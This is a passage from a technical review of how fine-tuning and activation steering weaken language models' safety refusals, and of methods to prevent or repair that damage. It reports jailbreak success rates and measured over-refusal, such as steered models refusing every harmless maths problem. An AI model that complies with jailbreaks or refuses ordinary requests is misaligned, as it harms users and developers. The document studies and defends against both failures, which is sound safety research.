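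The table shows the share of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded and the share of 250 harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Jailbreaks: SFT | Reasoned SFT | ORPO | Harmless refused: SFT | Reasoned SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

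All three models were hardest to jailbreak after ORPO, but ORPO also used different data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 about safety. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety data set, because it needed pairs of answers. Its advantage could come from training on more safety examples. The ORPO version of Llama also scored only 28.5 per cent on a general knowledge test where guessing would give about 25 per cent, so it may not have been very useful as an assistant.

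The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is fairer, because both used the same prompts. In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from reasoned SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the layers after reasoned SFT. The method of safety training therefore seems to affect how a model refuses as well as how often.

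The training method also affected steering. Nguyen and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction to its activations to make it safer. For Gemma trained with reasoned SFT, steering the layers where the direction was strongest cut the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 percentage points, while steering the layers with the most influence on the final refusal cut it by 5.8. For Gemma trained with ordinary SFT, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. The base model mattered at least as much. Steering barely changed Gemma's general-knowledge score, but reduced that of Llama trained with SFT from 35.5 per cent to zero.

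Small differences between methods may be due to chance, since 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance when the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice. More importantly, they did not fine-tune the finished models on anything else. Refusals that depend on many parts of a model might survive customisation better than those that depend on a few, but this study doesn't test that.

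### Random changes to activations and weights

Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering vectors weakened refusals, but Nikkumbh and colleagues found no such effect from two random weight changes, each as large as the change from fine-tuning. One random change raised the share of flagged Korean answers by 0.3 percentage points and the other lowered it by 0.3, while fine-tuning raised it by 14.1. This difference between random steering and random weight changes may seem odd, since the weights produce the activations that steering alters.

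The random weight changes may have hardly disturbed the activations, whereas the random steering vectors disturbed them heavily. A weight change ΔW shifts a matrix's output by ΔWx, so its effect depends on the input x. Training builds ΔW out of the inputs that each matrix receives, so the change acts strongly on similar inputs. A random ΔW has no such connection, and for a matrix with 4,000 columns it shifts the output for a typical input only about 1/63 as far as a ΔW of the same overall size concentrated on that input.

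The number of dimensions may matter too. An activation vector has a few thousand numbers, while the LoRA matrices for Tiny Aya contain about 30 million. The calculation by Springer and colleagues implies that a random direction is far less likely to overlap with a few sensitive ones in the larger space.

Larger random changes to the weights seem to affect safety. When Wei and colleagues removed 10 per cent of Llama 2's weights at random, the model became noticeably less safe, though its accuracy on ordinary tests also fell sharply. The random changes to Tiny Aya barely altered its task score, which was 6.32 for the original and 6.34 and 6.37 for the changed versions. These scores are consistent with the changes barely disturbing the activations, but they don't prove it, because random steering weakened Llama's refusals while hardly affecting its general knowledge.

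The experiments also used different models, requests and judges, and two random draws are few compared with the 1,000 vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tried. A direct test would enlarge a random weight change until it shifted the activations as far as the fine-tune did, then compare refusals. If the randomly changed model still refused, the direction of the shift would be what mattered. If it refused less, much of the apparent conflict would come from one study measuring the size of a disturbance in weights and the other measuring it in activations.

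## Preventing and repairing the damage

A developer can counter safety drift when choosing the training data, during training, after training or while the model runs. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty repair methods in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* and point out that researchers usually test each one on its own damaged model with its own judge. Several methods restore most of a model's refusals in such tests, but some also make it refuse more harmless requests or get worse at its task.

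### Choosing the training data

*SAFE-DRIFT* describes a way to pick examples that teach a task while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible. The developer supplies a large pool of possible training examples, a small set that defines the task, and a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate a gradient for every example. A gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, so it shows which way training on that example would push the model.
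2. Have the original model answer the reference prompts, and measure the curvature of its predictions there in each direction, as in the previous section.
3. Work out the update that helps the task most while keeping the predicted change on the reference prompts within a set limit.
4. Select the examples whose combined push comes closest to that update, then fine-tune on them as usual.

Step 3 divides the task's pull on the weights in each direction by the curvature in that direction plus a constant, α. Suppose the pull is 3 along a sensitive direction with a curvature of 9, and 1 along a direction with no curvature. If α is 1, the first pull shrinks to 0.3 and the second stays at 1.

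The benefit varied between tasks. When the method chose 15 per cent of a pool of 20,000 programming examples, the model improved at Python about as much as it did with randomly chosen examples. Its score on a test of stereotypes rose by 0.15 instead of 0.54, but results varied so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance. On medical questions, the model's truthfulness score fell by 3.8 points instead of 6.9, but its medical accuracy rose by 1.5 points instead of 3.3.

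These experiments did not measure refusals. A developer could use harmful requests as the reference prompts, but this might not be enough, because the method calculates its gradients once, at the original weights, and Springer and colleagues argue that training can turn towards sensitive directions later. Calculating a gradient for every example also takes a lot of computing power, and a developer with only a few hundred examples can't discard many. For preference data, filtering out pairs of similar answers serves much the same purpose.

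### Adding the model's own refusals

A simpler method is to mix refusals into the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues tried this on Tiny Aya, the multilingual model that gave more unsafe Korean answers after harmless fine-tuning. They gave the original model harmful prompts that they did not use for testing, and kept 47 answers that the guard labelled as safe refusals: 18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese. They repeated the fine-tuning on 1,800 harmless examples with either one copy of these refusals added (about 3 per cent of the data) or five copies (about 12 per cent).

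This method needs no special software and adds only a few minutes to training. It also suits hosted services that accept training data but don't give access to the weights, if they allow harmful prompts in the data. Using the model's own refusals may be safer than using another model's, since Zhang and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's safe answers could backfire. However, nobody has compared the two directly.

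### Gradient surgery

The same 47 refusals can instead restrict how training changes the weights. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents SafeGrad, which calculates two gradients at every training step: g from the developer's examples and a from the refusals. The gradient a points towards weights that would make the model's predictions differ more from those of a frozen, safety-trained copy. Training moves the weights against both gradients.

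If g · a is negative, learning the task would damage the refusals, so the method removes the part of g that conflicts with a:

g′ = g − ((g · a) ÷ (a · a)) × a

It then adds ρa to pull the model back towards refusing, where ρ sets the strength of the pull. For example, if g is (1, −3) and a is (1, 1), then g · a is −2 and a · a is 2, so g′ is (2, −2), which is at right angles to a. With ρ at 0.5, the combined gradient is (2.5, −1.5).

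SafeGrad resembles KL-regularised tuning, but it compares the model with the original on harmful prompts instead of the developer's own prompts. It also checks for conflict at every step, which the theory of Springer and colleagues suggests a defence must do. It slowed training by about 14 per cent in the experiments on Tiny Aya.

The table compares the repairs, averaged over two seeds. The guard, Qwen3Guard, supplied all the percentages.

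| Training | Flagged Korean answers to harmful requests | Harmless English requests refused | Harmless Korean requests refused | Task score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 6.32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.87 |
| Gradient surgery | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 5.87 |
| Refusals added once | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% | 5.90 |
| Refusals added in five copies | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.88 |

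Using five copies of the refusals removed most of the rise in flagged Korean answers, but the model then refused 13 or 14 more of the 250 harmless English requests than the original had. Gradient surgery barely changed over-refusal but removed less of the damage. Neither method recovered the lost task score.

Five copies did better than gradient surgery on Korean answers by 2.7 points (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2). Some of that advantage may come from the guard, because mixing teaches the model to refuse in explicit phrases that a guard can easily recognise, and nobody has read the repaired models' answers. The refusals mixed into training also came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so they may help less against requests from real users.

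Gradient surgery does not always keep over-refusal low. On the Granite model, it reduced flagged Korean answers by 13.7 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the share of harmless English requests refused rose from 9.6 per cent to between 21.6 and 25.2 per cent, depending on the seed.

### Patching the finished weights

Mixing and gradient surgery both require the developer to train again. A developer who has only the finished model can try task arithmetic, which adds a correction to its weights:

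patched weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained weights − base weights)

The difference in brackets is what safety training changed. For example, if safety training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and that weight is 0.45 in the fine-tuned model, a patch with α = 0.2 raises it to 0.47.

Applying the patch takes seconds, but the developer also needs the two reference models. Seth and colleagues made their safety-trained reference by applying DPO to a public set of human preferences. Those seconds don't include the time needed for that training, which could go wrong in the ways that Razin and colleagues describe.

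The strength α matters a great deal. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, then tried several patches. The table gives refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests and accuracy on medical questions.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
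| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge adjusts each layer separately, according to how closely the layer lines up with the changes from safety training. It took 4.3 seconds and recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench. In a separate run, task arithmetic, which is also meant to restore safety, cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and medical accuracy to 20.7 per cent when applied at full strength.

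These methods assume that the weights contain a usable safety direction. Ponkshe and colleagues found that such directions overlap heavily with those for ordinary abilities, which may be why a strong patch damages those abilities so much.

### SafeTune's comparison

The medical patches come from SafeTune, a software library that collects these repair methods and evaluates them with one set of tests. The company Lexsi Labs built the library and wrote the paper that evaluates it. The licence allows free use for research and auditing, but commercial users need a separate one, so the company has an interest in showing that the damage is common and repairable.

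Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data, using LoRA and one pass through the data each time. The average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests fell for 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Original refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
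| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on maths did little harm to any model, and training on general instructions harmed all of them. But after training on code, one model lost 64.5 points and another lost only 0.3, so a developer can't predict the damage from the subject of the data alone.

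The next table shows average refusal rates (%) after repair. Unlearning here means negative preference optimisation, which works like DPO with only the rejected half of each pair. It needs a set of harmful answers to make less likely and a set of ordinary answers to preserve.

| Model and data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | Gradient surgery | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
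| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

The quick patch was enough after mild damage, but the slower methods achieved higher refusal rates after heavier damage. The comparison isn't equal, though, because gradient surgery starts from the original model, while task arithmetic and unlearning start from the damaged one. The table also shows the best result for each kind of repair. Seven other methods that act during training barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over between model families.

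Every figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Seth and colleagues don't treat the results as a ranking. They used one training recipe and did not test jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation.

Results can also differ across the seven benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1 per cent of those in AdvBench. Different scoring methods may explain some of this gap. The researchers used a language model to judge the HarmBench answers, but for AdvBench they looked for typical refusal phrases at the start of the answer, which would miss refusals worded differently. The smaller Llama model in the medical case refused more on AdvBench than on HarmBench, so a developer can't assume that one of them is stricter.

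### Why more refusals may not mean more safety

After unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B refused 99.1 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 78.1 per cent for the original model. This average doesn't show whether the repair made the model safer than before or made it refuse almost everything. SafeTune measures over-refusal separately, but the repair table doesn't include it.

Ability tests can rule out some useless models. One method, SCRUB, reduced accuracy on school mathematics to zero, whereas models repaired with gradient surgery scored 8.9 points higher on mathematics and 10.1 points higher on law than ordinary fine-tuned models. But a model can be good at mathematics and still refuse a harmless question about killing weeds.

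A refusal rate also leaves out harm that involves no refusal at all, such as a biased decision or bad medical advice.

### Building safety into a steering vector

A developer who steers a model can include safety examples when making the vector. Xiong and colleagues tested this with a method called STEER-BIND. They paired 50 harmless instructions with the beginnings of helpful answers and 50 harmful prompts with the beginnings of refusals, then extracted a direction the same way they extracted their compliance vector. The method adds almost no overhead. The table shows their results for Llama 3.

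| Measure | No steering | Compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, direct requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Attack success, automated attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2% | 0% | 1% |

STEER-BIND avoided nearly all the damage, but it achieved very little because the original model already refused only 2 per cent of harmless requests. Its vector may be safer simply because it changes the model less. Goyal and Daumé's vectors, which also drew on refusals of harmful requests, reduced over-refusal much more but made every model easier to jailbreak.

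The results also vary between runs. With the compliance vector, the automated attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on the same model in the main experiment, compared with 93 per cent here. The 3-point difference between STEER-BIND and no steering is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Cleaning a finished vector

The method of Li and Kasneci has stronger evidence behind it. As the section on opening words described, it removes a learned direction from a finished vector, which brought attack success rates back to near or below their original levels. If r is the learned direction, with a length of 1, the cleaned vector is:

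v* = v − (r · v) × r

To find r, the developer needs harmful prompts (some of them embedded in jailbreaks), harmless prompts, and prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. The search does not change the model's weights, and it sets limits on over-refusal and any loss of the steering effect.

Cleaning also kept most of the steering effect. Cleaned vectors averaged 105 per cent of the original effect for Qwen2.5-7B, 113 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 88 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of ordinary instructions hardly changed, but refusals of suspicious-looking, harmless requests rose by up to about 4 points compared with the uncleaned vector.

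The limits were essential. In a test on Llama, dropping the limit on over-refusal raised the refusal rate for harmless requests 13 points above the unsteered model's, and dropping both limits, which meant optimising only for safety, raised it by 50.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Conditional steering compares each request's activations with a stored pattern for harmful requests, and adds a refusal vector only if the two are similar enough. This should leave harmless requests unaffected, but how well it works depends on the similarity threshold and the examples the developer used to set it.

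Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, propose a method without a threshold. It multiplies the activations by a matrix, Δ, and adds the result to them:

steered h = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength. The developer chooses Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. This takes two steps:

1. Record the activations for many harmless prompts and find the directions in which they have almost no component. These directions make up the null space. Restrict Δ to respond only to them.
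2. Within that restriction, use least squares to find the matrix that comes closest to turning the activations for harmful prompts into the refusal vector.

Suppose two harmless requests have activations (2, 0) and (5, 0), which differ only in the left-hand number. A harmful request has activations (3, 2), and the refusal vector is (−1, 1). A matrix can multiply the right-hand number by −0.5 to give the first output and by 0.5 to give the second. This turns (3, 2) into (−1, 1) and both harmless activations into (0, 0). In a real model, harmless activations extend to some degree in every direction, so the method treats the directions where they are smallest as empty.

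Calculating the matrix needs no training by trial and error, but the matrix is large, with nearly 17 million numbers for each steered layer in a model whose activation vector has 4,096. The table compares AlphaSteer with conditional steering on the share of jailbreaks the model resisted, averaged across seven kinds, and on its accuracy in school mathematics.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: no steering | Conditional | AlphaSteer | Maths: no steering | Conditional | AlphaSteer |
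|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 81% | 92% | 81% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 67% | 97% | 96% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 73% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 79% |

Conditional steering made all three models fail every mathematics problem. Sheng and colleagues think its rule misclassified the problems as harmful, so the models refused them. A better threshold might have prevented this, and the team had more reason to tune its own method, AlphaSteer, than a rival one. But the failure shows how badly a condition can fail on a kind of request its examples didn't cover. AlphaSteer could have the same weakness if its sample of harmless prompts left out a kind of request important to the product.

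Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on released models, not customised ones. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a developer would have to recalculate Δ after each round of training. It is also unclear how well AlphaSteer would work alongside another steering vector, such as one for JSON output.

### A loan adviser that passed the general test

Seth and colleagues give an example of damage that ordinary safety tests almost missed. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help a lender assess credit risk. Fair-lending rules bar lenders from basing decisions on characteristics such as sex or religion, so the researchers also wrote adversarial prompts to try to make the model break those rules. After fine-tuning, they patched the weights and then added steering.

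| Version | Refusals of general harmful requests | Refusals of fair-lending prompts | Answers that cited protected characteristics | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Patched | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Patched and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

Fine-tuning reduced general refusals by only 4 points, a drop that a developer might well accept. On fair-lending prompts, refusals fell from 8.3 per cent to zero, and nearly every answer now used a protected characteristic to justify the decision.

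The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the test probably used 24 prompts. In that case, the original model refused two, the fine-tuned model none, the patched model one and the steered model two. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The rise in answers that cited protected characteristics, from 16 to 23, is better evidence. It would be statistically significant by McNemar's test regardless of which individual answers changed.

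The repairs reversed less than half of that rise. The final model still cited protected characteristics in 20 of the 24 answers, although its general refusal rate was 6 points higher than the original's. A lender that judged the repair by general refusals would conclude that the model was safer than before fine-tuning, even though it was still worse at the kind of safety that mattered most for the product.

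Strong steering in the late layers, where the researchers' analysis had located the problem, severely damaged the model's usefulness. Gentler steering in the early layers worked better. The researchers also filtered the model's answers, but did not measure the filter's effect separately.

### Deciding whether to release

The repairs available to a developer depend on their access to the model. Someone who still controls the training can add refusals to the data or use gradient surgery. Someone with only the finished weights can try a patch first, since it takes seconds, and then unlearning if the patch isn't enough. Customers of most hosted services can only add refusals to their training data or put a filter around the model.

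Any repair is another customisation, so the repaired model needs the minimum test set again. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the steering vector, layers or strength changes. The same reasoning applies to training:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New training data, or retraining on the same data | Everything, in every language the product serves, because even a new seed can change the result |
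| New steering vector or layer | Everything, with the vector on and off |
| New steering strength | Direct requests, automated attacks, over-refusal and coherence, at every strength the product will use |
| New combination, such as a fine-tune with a vector | Everything, on the exact combination, after recalculating any vector, threshold or matrix that depends on the model's activations |

Even a small change in steering strength can justify new safety tests. Reducing the strength can make a model more dangerous if the stronger setting had left it too incoherent to give a usable harmful answer. A quick check with direct requests could miss most of the damage, since it was under simple jailbreaks that Li and colleagues often saw rises of more than 30 points for certain traits.

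The developer should set limits before seeing the results. For example, it might require that an automated attacker's success rate rise by no more than 5 percentage points over the original model's, and the over-refusal rate by no more than 3. The whole confidence interval should fall within the limit, not just the estimate. Limits for the product's particular risks, such as biased lending, should be absolute rather than relative to the original model, because the original model may be unacceptable too.

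If the model still exceeds a limit after repair, or if the repair removes most of the customisation's benefit, the developer should abandon the customisation or restrict the product to uses where the failure can't cause harm. The developer should therefore also compare the repaired model with the original model given a better prompt, which may do the job well enough.

Going back to the original model is usually easy, but it would not solve the lender's problem, because that model cited protected characteristics in two-thirds of its answers to the fair-lending prompts. The lender would need to use a different model or keep the original out of loan decisions.
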